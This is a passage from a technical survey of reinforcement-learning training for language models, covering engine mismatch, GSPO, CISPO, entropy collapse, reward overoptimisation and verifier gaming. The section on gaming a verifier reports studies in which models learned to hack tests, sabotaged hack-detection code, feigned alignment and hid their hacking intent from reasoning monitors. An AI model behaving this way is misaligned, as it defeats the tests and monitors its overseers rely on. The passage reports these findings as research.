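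The team first trained with REINFORCE, taking one gradient step per batch so that no update used old data. With vLLM, the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B improved until step 280 and then declined. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its AIME 2024 accuracy from 29.3% to 6.7%. With VeXact, the same set-up reached a reward of 0.753 and an accuracy of 53.4%. The dense model Qwen3-1.7B, which uses all its parameters for every token, was also much more stable with VeXact. Only the engine differed between the runs, so mismatch alone can cause a collapse.

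GRPO's clipping did not keep training stable with vLLM. In runs with several gradient steps per batch, Qwen3-1.7B kept a training reward of about 0.93 with VeXact, but the reward fell with both of the common ways of using vLLM that were tested. When the trainer recomputed the sampling probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero around step 1,665. When the trainer used the probabilities reported by vLLM, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. Runs with two other random seeds led to the same conclusion.

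A numerical example shows what recomputation leaves out. Suppose the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.10, the trainer gives it 0.20 with the same weights, and a gradient step raises the trainer's figure to 0.22. The full ratio has two parts:

$$\frac{0.22}{0.10} = \frac{0.22}{0.20} \times \frac{0.20}{0.10} = 1.1 \times 2.$$

Recomputation includes only the factor of 1.1 from learning and leaves out the factor of 2 from mismatch. Using the inference engine's figure gives the correct ratio of 2.2, but the gradient still improves the trainer's version of the policy. In the first ten steps of a test on grade-school mathematics, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

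### Weights, masks and precision

Truncated importance sampling multiplies a token's PPO term by the missing factor, up to a limit $\tau$:

$$\min\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{train}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{rollout}}},\; \tau\Big).$$

The limit stops a few tokens with extreme mismatches from dominating the update, while masking removes such data. IcePop, from the developers of the Ling models, drops a token's gradient when this factor leaves a set range. Other methods reject a whole response when its accumulated mismatch is too large. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) describes a version where rejected tokens still count when the loss is averaged, so rejecting many responses also makes the update smaller.

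Combining truncated weights with the rejection of whole responses worked best when remedies were compared with a VeXact run, which has no mismatch. The training reward closely followed that of the VeXact run. Rejecting responses based on the mismatch alone worked better than using the full ratio, which also includes what the policy has learned. The thresholds came from earlier work, and developers without an engine like VeXact have no mismatch-free run to tune them against.

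Qi and colleagues found the opposite, that truncating the weights made their runs collapse sooner. They suspect that truncation weakens the signal from rare tokens, whose ratios vary most. The two results may be compatible, because the comparison with VeXact tested truncation only together with the rejection of responses. Both teams found that recomputed probabilities are a poor basis for limiting the update. When Qi and colleagues switched DPPO to recomputed probabilities, a stable run collapsed. Skipping the recomputation also reduces the computation needed for training by about 25%.

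Higher numerical precision reduces the mismatch at its source. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values but keeps few digits. FP16 also uses 16 bits but rounds eight times more finely, though its narrower range makes very small and very large values harder to store. Two teams cited in the VeXact paper found that FP16 made training more stable. The 8-bit format FP8, which needs less compute, has the opposite effect. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GRPO with clip-higher collapsed in both settings that used FP8, while the divergence-based methods stayed stable.

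### Stale rollouts

Rollouts also go out of date as the policy learns, especially in asynchronous training, where the policy keeps changing while long responses are still being generated.

Clipping limits the effect of old data but adds bias, as *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) illustrates. Suppose a token's ratio has risen to 1.3 and its true advantage is zero, but noise makes the estimate +1 or −1 with equal probability. Clipping removes the gradient when the estimate is +1 and keeps it when the estimate is −1. The average push is therefore −0.65 instead of zero, so training lowers the token's probability. Without clipping, this bias disappears, but a few very large ratios can dominate the gradient.

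The VeXact paper cites evidence that PPO's clipping helps with old data but fails with mismatch. One reason is that clipping takes effect only when a ratio leaves its range, while mismatch distorts the gradient from the first step. In the toy case from the first section, the gradients of the log-probabilities, 0.4 for A and −0.6 for B, average zero when the policy writes A 60% of the time. If the inference engine writes A 65% of the time, the average becomes 0.05, and any constant part of the advantage now moves the policy. A 2026 method called score centering calculates this average under the sampling policy and subtracts it.

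### GSPO and mixture-of-experts models

Both problems are worse in mixture-of-experts models. For each token, a small network called a router chooses which parts of the model, called experts, to use. A slight numerical difference can make the router choose a different expert, which can sharply change the token's probability. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that after one gradient step on the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts chosen for the same response were different.

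An earlier solution, routing replay, stores the old policy's expert choices and reuses them when computing the ratios. A later version, R3, reuses the choices made in the inference engine while generating the response. Replay requires extra memory and communication between machines.

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) avoids replay by using a single ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i = \Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\Big)^{1/|y_i|}, \qquad J_{\text{GSPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(s_i, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,A_i\big)\Big].$$

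The exponent makes $s_i$ the geometric mean of the token ratios, so sharp rises and falls largely cancel. It also keeps $s_i$ very close to 1, so Zheng and colleagues set the clipping limits at 0.9997 and 1.0004. If one token in a 1,000-token response doubles in probability and the others don't change, $s_i$ is 1.0007, which is enough to clip the whole response when its advantage is positive. The same limits allow larger changes in the total probability of longer responses. Before clipping starts, that probability can rise by a factor of 1.5 at 1,000 tokens and by a factor of 55 at 10,000.

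GSPO trained a fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B stably without replay. With the same compute, it scored higher on mathematics and programming tests than GRPO with replay, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens. Alibaba's Qwen team then used GSPO to train its Qwen3 models.

Zheng and colleagues argue that GRPO misuses its ratios, because a correction based on one sampled token per position can't account for the difference between two distributions. But the samples average out over many responses, and GSPO's weight is not an exact correction either, because of the exponent in $s_i$. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested GSPO on Qwen3-30B-A3B with and without the weights, keeping the clipping in both cases. The learning curves mostly overlapped, so GSPO's benefit probably comes from clipping whole responses.

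Later comparisons were less favourable to GSPO than the original one. On dense Qwen3 models, Gan and colleagues found that GSPO performed about as well as DAPO. *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) points out that extreme token ratios can still dominate GSPO's single ratio. A variant called geometric-mean policy optimisation keeps the token ratios separate to reduce the influence of extreme values.

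### CISPO

Clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO) addresses the loss of gradients from rare tokens. The developers of *MiniMax-M1* (2025) noticed that words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often begin a new line of reasoning, had low probabilities in their base model. After the first gradient step on a batch, their ratios were often so high that clipping excluded them from the remaining steps. CISPO limits the ratio but keeps the gradient:

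$$J_{\text{CISPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{sg}\big(\text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\, A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,\big].$$

The stop-gradient operator sg makes the software treat the clipped ratio as a constant. If a token has an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 3, and the upper limit on the ratio is 2, PPO gives the token no gradient, while CISPO gives it twice the ordinary policy gradient.

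CISPO therefore limits how strongly a token affects one step but not how far its probability can move over many steps. In Qi and colleagues' small test, it collapsed as the mismatch between the engines grew. It also collapsed on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base without routing replay. MiniMax nevertheless kept the method, and *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes using it to train on long agent tasks, with the lower limit set to zero so that it clips only large ratios. Lambert notes that CISPO and GSPO both came from developers of very large mixture-of-experts models, where token ratios are least reliable. MiniMax's continued use shows that CISPO can work in a large system, but not that it would be stable without that system's other safeguards.

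### How entropy collapses

A policy can also fail without a sudden spike if it becomes too deterministic to find new solutions. *What Broke &amp; Why* describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing successful tokens narrows the policy's choices, the narrower policy finds fewer new solutions, and training then reinforces an even narrower set.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give a formula for the change in entropy. It describes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each choice, trained by natural policy gradient, a variant that adjusts each step to its effect on the policy's probabilities. With a learning rate of $\eta$,

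$$H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, \text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a \mid s),\, A(s,a)\big).$$

Entropy falls when likely choices have high advantages, and rises when unlikely ones do. In the toy case, the likelier response, A, also has the higher reward, so the covariance is positive (0.10) and entropy falls. If the two rewards were swapped, the covariance would be −0.10 and entropy would rise. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, a closely related covariance stayed positive throughout, and the measured changes in entropy followed it.

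Clipping adds to the decline in entropy. According to research cited in *BandPO*, clipping at the upper limit lowers entropy and clipping at the lower limit raises it. When the limits are equal, the upper one has more effect, so entropy falls even when rewards are random.

### The link between entropy and reward

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. For each model, a curve with two fitted constants, $a$ and $b$, described the relation between accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$:

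$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

At zero entropy this gives $R = b - a$, the predicted ceiling on accuracy. For example, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.6$, accuracy is 42% at an entropy of 0.6, 49% at 0.1 and 50% at zero, so a policy that has used up most of its entropy can gain little more accuracy. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point. GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm followed the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B.

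The fit is useful for forecasting, but it does not show that low entropy causes the plateau. Accuracy rises as entropy falls, so a smooth curve can link them even if both depend on something else, such as the policy running out of problems it can learn to solve. Cui and colleagues also caution that other models, and training on older data, have shown different patterns.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that higher entropy did not reliably come with higher accuracy across the methods tested. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models with 3 and 7 billion parameters still solved 61% and 71% of the MATH-500 problems, respectively.

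### Tests of entropy remedies

The traditional remedy for entropy collapse is to add an entropy bonus to the objective. In Cui and colleagues' tests, bonus coefficients of 0.001 and below had little effect, 0.01 made entropy explode, and 0.005 kept it steady but did not improve accuracy. A KL penalty towards the reference policy also steadied entropy, but it lowered accuracy. Research cited in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, only delays the collapse.

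Cui and colleagues instead restrict the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. In the first step of training Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average contribution of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a random selection of high-covariance tokens, equal in number to 0.02% of the batch. KL-Cov adds a penalty for drifting from the sampling policy to the tokens with the highest covariance. The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests:

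| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Clip-higher raised entropy and accuracy early on, but training later became unstable. The covariance methods did not prevent every collapse either. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Clip-Cov solved 60.8% of MATH-500 at step 3,600 but only 0.2% at step 4,000. Nearly all its responses were failing by then, so the rewards in a group were usually equal and provided no signal to help it recover.

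Other methods act on correct answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that tokens with positive advantages cause most of the entropy collapse, and reduces it by changing their weight in the loss. *UloRL* (2025) leaves out only the tokens in correct answers that the policy already predicts with high confidence. In its experiments, entropy rose instead of falling. This is consistent with the covariance formula, because a high-probability token with a positive advantage usually lowers entropy.

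### Measurements that warn of trouble

Early warning matters because a collapse can be hard to undo. Zheng and colleagues report that returning to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the settings often failed to restore training after a GRPO run collapsed.

Entropy and response length are easy to track, but neither has a single correct value. A rapid fall in entropy suggests that exploration is ending, while a rapid rise can accompany gibberish. Length is more informative when tracked with the share of responses that reach an answer. When the Clip-Cov run failed, its responses grew to the token limit, and the share with a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%.

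The spread of the probability ratios can reveal problems that their average does not. In the VeXact experiments, the run with recomputed probabilities was already losing reward during its first 700 steps, but the usual estimates of KL divergence looked normal because they compared the trainer with itself and so could not detect the mismatch. Developers can compare the two engines' probabilities directly and record the largest differences as well as the mean. Qi and colleagues found that reward became more erratic as a larger share of tokens had very large drops in probability.

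A spike in the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, is a common sign of instability, but it can come late. With recomputed probabilities, the spike came after the reward first fell. When the trainer used vLLM's own probabilities, the reward fell without a comparable jump in the loss.

Training reward alone is not enough to judge a run. The DAPO paper reports that this reward rose steadily in most runs, but its final level often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out problems, which the paper interprets as a sign of overfitting to the training set. Regular tests on held-out problems can detect this. If developers also use those tests to choose when to stop training, they need a separate set of problems for the final score.

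## What maximising the reward does to the model

A stable run can still make a model worse, because the policy improves only at what the reward measures. With right-or-wrong rewards, training raises the chance that the verifier accepts a response. The reward does not distinguish a sound solution from a lucky one, or a policy that can produce ten different solutions from one that repeats a single solution.

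### The objective behind the updates

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward on a prompt is the success rate $p$, and the plain policy gradient raises $p$. GRPO and DAPO also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that this division changes the objective. Subtracting $p$ as a baseline leaves the gradient unchanged on average, so

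$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}\big[(R-p)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\Big] = \frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big).$$

The last step holds because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Rejection sampling, which discards wrong responses and averages the gradients of the right ones, comes close to raising $\log p$ instead. The table shows how much weight each objective gives to the same small improvement in $p$:

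| Success rate | Plain gradient, $p$ | Division by the standard deviation, $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | Rejection sampling, $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 1 | 10.1 | 1.0 |

GRPO therefore gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts than the plain gradient does. These prompts still don't dominate the update, because $\nabla p$ is small when the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. The finite size of real groups also weakens the effect. With 16 responses, Davis and Recht's exact formula gives a weight of about 3.7 at a success rate of 1% and 1.9 at 50%. The weight at 1% isn't higher because most groups on such a hard prompt contain no right answer.

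DAPO's dynamic sampling keeps the relative weights of prompts the same on average, because the groups it drops had no gradient and refilling the batch scales up all the others equally. DAPO's token-level loss changes the weights, since longer responses count for more. VAPO does not divide by each prompt's standard deviation, so with $\lambda = 1$ its clipped objective would raise $p$ itself, at least on the first gradient step. The derivation leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

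Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to $p$. On a single prompt they all have the same maximum, and a flexible enough policy could reach $p = 1$ on every prompt under any of them. The choice matters when a limited amount of training has to be divided among prompts. No choice of objective helps with a prompt the policy never solves, because there is no right answer to reinforce.

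### Overoptimisation of a learned reward

A reward model only approximates what people want. Training a language model to score higher on it usually improves the responses at first, but after a certain point the score keeps rising while their quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) was the first paper to measure this carefully. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model replaced them. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. The policy had already gone through SFT, and most runs had no KL penalty.

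The gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the curve that fitted best was

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = a/b - 1$. The score is back to its starting level at $\log d = a/b$, where $d$ is $e$ times as large and the KL divergence about 7.4 times as large. With illustrative values of $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 0.90 when the divergence is 20, and all the improvement is gone by 148.

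Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so a policy could be optimised further against them before its gold score fell. Proxies of every size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The gold score of a 6-billion-parameter policy rose less than that of the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but it peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy sooner.

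In the runs with a KL penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty coefficient. The penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, so Gao and colleagues compare it to early stopping. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has half the variance of the gold score. Selecting responses with a high proxy score then raises the gold score, on average, by two thirds as much as the proxy score, and stronger selection raises it further. For the gold score to fall, the proxy's errors must be worse among the responses that training makes more likely.

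The same curve fits methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

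### How far preference data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true qualities of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the policy may move a KL divergence of $K$ from the reference and the data contain $M$ comparisons, the average gain in quality is at most

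$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2qM)\}},$$

where $q$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With $q = 1$ and 300,000 comparisons, the second term is 13.3, so a divergence beyond 13.3 cannot raise the bound. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 24%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in quality. However, they optimised by picking the best of several responses or by reweighting the reference policy's probabilities, and did not run PPO or GRPO.

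That difference matters because methods differ in how much KL divergence they need to raise the proxy's score. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses has a divergence of only 5.9, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed much more for the same increase. A limit measured for one method is therefore a poor guide to the other. The bound also levels off where Gao's curve falls, so it describes the most that the data can support, not the damage from optimising further.

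### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A KL limit is meant to contain reward errors by keeping the policy close to responses that the reward model can judge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. The policy can then raise its average reward without limit by occasionally producing responses with enormous errors. Because it produces them so rarely, its KL divergence from the reference stays near zero.

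Suppose that under the reference policy, the chance of a reward above $x$ is $1/x^2$. This tail is heavy. A light tail, for comparison, has a chance of $e^{-x}$. In each row below, the policy produces a small share of extreme responses and otherwise behaves like the reference. This adds about 20 to its average reward with the heavy tail and about 10 with the light one:

| Reward of the extreme responses | Share of responses | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
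|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| Above 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty shrinks almost to zero as the extreme responses get rarer and more extreme. In the last row, the quality of 99.99% of responses is unchanged, although the average reward has risen by about 20. With the light tail, the divergence stays at about 10. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the optimal policy's quality without limit.

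They then examined two open reward models, Starling 7B and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, which suggests light tails. An adversarial search found higher-scoring text, but using it in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. The theorem therefore describes a possible failure that these reward models did not show.

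Kwa and colleagues did not train a policy. They acknowledge that bad policies with low divergence can exist without training ever finding them, and that real errors are probably not independent of quality. They worry most about training with a cap on the divergence, or with a $\beta$ adjusted to hit a target, as in Ziegler's runs. A policy at its cap can earn still more reward by making its hacks more severe, and giving up some quality is an easy way to free up divergence for this.

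*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not repair the reward. It proposes correcting the reward for possible errors before optimising it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead proposes penalising large gradients. This steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward and where, according to the paper, the reward model should be more accurate.

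A better value model may help with some kinds of reward error. *VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) trains the value model with the information bottleneck described earlier and extra losses based on a frozen language model's entropy and perplexity. It reports better results than PPO and GRPO on dialogue, mathematics and science questions with noisy rewards. This approach should work best on random noise, which averages out. If a reward model consistently overrates long answers, a value model trained to predict its scores will overrate them too.

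### A value model as the reward

A September 2026 experiment in *Unlocking the Critic* shows overoptimisation under conditions close to those of current reasoning models. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 45,000 worked solutions, then trained it with ordinary PPO and a mathematics verifier. They froze the value model from that run and used its final prediction as the only reward while they continued training the policy. The updates used PPO's clipped objective with $\lambda = 1$, one gradient step per batch and no KL penalty.

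The value model had a bias that the policy could exploit. When two responses to the same problem were both right or both wrong, it tended to give the longer one a lower score. The team therefore subtracted an estimate of the length effect, at several strengths. The starting policy scored 21.2 on AIME 2026:

| Strength of the length correction | Highest AIME 2026 score | Final score | Change in response length |
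|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.8 | 17.1 | −35% |
| 16% | 24.2 | 22.1 | −4% |
| 34% | 25.4 | 19.6 | +13% |
| 56% | 29.2 | 16.2 | +34% |

With the strongest correction, the policy peaked at 29.2, compared with 25.0 for PPO with the verifier, but the gain then disappeared. The 29.2 is the best of many noisy evaluations in one run, and the team's adjustment for this lowers it to 25.7. A second run with GRPO-style advantages also rose, to 28.3, and then fell to 15.8 by the end.

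By the end of the first run, the model stated its answer an average of 68 times per response, up from fewer than two at the start, and 97% of responses hit the length limit. The usual warning signs did not appear, as entropy barely changed and the value model's average score stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate. Only the held-out tests and the count of repeated answers revealed the problem.

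*Unlocking the Critic* reports that the decline stopped when the corrected score was converted to a reward of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it, so that a response that had already passed could earn nothing more. Three runs with this reward stayed stable for over 300 steps. A checkpoint from one of them averaged 41.1 on four tests, compared with 41.8 for PPO with the verifier and 40.0 for the starting policy. The gap between the reward and actual correctness still widened slowly, and by step 300 the value model was accepting 4.5 to 5.4 percentage points more responses than the verifier would have.

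### Gaming a verifier

A verifier that returns 0 or 1 rules out the extreme scores in Kwa and colleagues' theorem. *DAPO* relied on a verifier to avoid reward hacking, and Yuan and colleagues argued that verifiers are harder to game. This is plausible for mathematics problems with integer answers, since a random guess at an AIME answer has a one in a thousand chance of being right. But a verifier, too, checks only a stand-in for the task, and in programming the stand-in can be much easier to satisfy than the task.

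Anthropic showed this in November 2025 in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew could be hacked. The model learned to cheat, for example by exiting the program with a success code before any test could fail.

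The effects spread beyond programming as the model learned to hack, and it became more likely to pretend to be aligned and to cooperate with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chat but left some misbehaviour in agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable in that setting largely prevented this wider misbehaviour, although the hacking continued. The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and described the hacks in advance, so the study shows what hacking can lead to but doesn't measure how often it arises unaided.

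Penalising hacks can lead a model to hide them. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model for planning hacks in its written reasoning. It kept hacking but stopped revealing its intent. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* reported a similar result in October 2026, after a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty would have seemed to work if only the shortcuts visible in the reasoning had been counted. Each company studied its own models and training systems, so these results don't isolate the effect of a particular algorithm or of a reference penalty.

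Judging from their formulas, some features of DAPO and VAPO could speed up the spread of a hack. Suppose 15 of 16 responses to a very hard problem fail without cheating, and one passes by cheating. GRPO and DAPO give the cheating response an advantage of +3.87, the largest possible in a group of that size. DAPO's dynamic sampling keeps the prompt because of the hack, but would have dropped it if all 16 responses had failed. VAPO's imitation loss is also strongest when accepted responses are rare. None of the experiments in this section tests these inferences.

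A theorem about GRPO makes the underlying condition explicit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) supposes that a share $c$ of responses contain sound reasoning, that the verifier accepts sound reasoning with probability $g$ and unsound reasoning with probability $h$, and that the rewards have standard deviation $s$. The average advantage of a response with sound reasoning is then

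$$\frac{(1-c)(g-h)}{s}.$$

If 20% of responses are sound and the verifier accepts 90% of these but only 30% of unsound ones, the average advantage of sound responses is +0.97, so training makes sound reasoning more common. The paper assumes that $g$, the acceptance rate for sound responses, is larger than $h$, the rate for unsound ones. If a shortcut reverses this, so that the verifier accepts 60% of sound responses and 95% of unsound ones, the advantage becomes −0.86 and the same algorithm makes sound reasoning less common.

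A KL penalty does not reliably help here either. The penalised optimum keeps equally rewarded responses in their reference proportions, so neither honest solutions nor hacks become more common relative to the other. If honest solutions outnumber hacks four to one among the reference policy's accepted responses, they still do at the optimum.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compared one policy shared across prompts with separate policies for each prompt. Sharing suppressed hacking in some settings and amplified it in others. Where it suppressed hacking, raising $\beta$ to 0.3 removed the benefit and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. In the most extreme case of amplification, with plain gradient descent, every accepted response from the shared policy was a hack and its accuracy fell to zero, while the separate policies hacked less than the starting model. GRPO with groups of eight showed the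 same switch from suppression to amplification.

### New abilities or sharper old ones

Training can raise a policy's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 80% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Its average single-attempt accuracy rises from 10% to 40%. With 64 attempts per problem, however, the starting model would almost always solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

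Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after training with verifiers, mostly starting from pretrained models without SFT. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the starting models caught up and often overtook them. The researchers conclude that training mainly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce.

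Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a milder version of this result in *SPS*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 questions and tested it every 100 steps with 128 attempts per problem. The share of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once did not rise steadily with training in any of the three runs.

They attribute this to a squeezing effect. Suppose a policy gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The third leads to a wrong answer, so an update lowers its score. With a separate parameter for each token and a learning rate of 1, the new probabilities are 0.956, 0.042 and 0.002. Penalising the third token has more than halved the probability of the second, which was not penalised, because the dominant token gained all the probability that the other two lost.

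Their remedy alternates reinforcement learning with training the policy to imitate a sample of its own earlier responses, with an emphasis on unlikely ones. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 63.3% of the problems in BRUMO, a mathematics contest, within 128 attempts, 10 points more than with GRPO.

The main evidence on the other side comes from ProRL, the prolonged training method that resets its reference policy. ProRL argues that earlier runs were too short and covered too few kinds of task. It used GRPO, with DAPO's clip-higher and dynamic sampling and an active KL penalty, to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned long reasoning through SFT. The trained model solved some problems, especially logic puzzles, that the starting model failed at every attempt. On mathematics tests where the starting model was already strong, the rate of solving a problem at least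 once in many attempts improved little or fell.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Training sharpened existing abilities where the starting model was strong, and extended them where it was weak and the training was long and varied. A model that fails a few hundred times in a row may still succeed once in ten thousand attempts, so those failures don't prove that it lacks the ability. But if training raises its success rate from one in ten thousand to one in two, the model has gained a new ability for most practical purposes.

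In the *Start Classifying* results described earlier, DAPO more than tripled single-attempt accuracy but barely raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. Ordinary PPO lowered that share, while PPO with an improved value model clearly raised it. Part of the loss of variety may therefore come from poor advantage estimates rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Why the penalised objective allows narrow outputs

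In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that even perfect optimisation of the usual objective often produces a policy with little variety, although developers often expect the KL penalty to preserve it. Two properties of the closed-form optimum support this claim.

Maximising a KL-penalised reward turns small differences in reward into huge differences in probability. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one earns 0.1 more, the optimum makes it $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times as likely as the other, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. At $\beta = 0.001$, a common setting, that factor is $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly proves that the penalised optimum gives every response a probability above zero, but its conclusion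 that the optimum cannot collapse does not follow, because a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice.

The objective also leaves the relative probabilities of equally rewarded answers as they were in the reference policy, at any $\beta$, as right answers A and B illustrated earlier. It therefore does not narrow the choice among these right answers, but it keeps any existing imbalance between them.

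GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. Across several values of $\beta$, starting at 0.001, all but one of the runs ended with the policy giving only one answer, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The closed-form optimum would have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so training probably narrowed the policy further than the objective requires.

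The plain policy gradient can do this by itself. If a policy has a separate parameter for each answer, the gradient changes the log of the ratio between right answers A and B at a rate of

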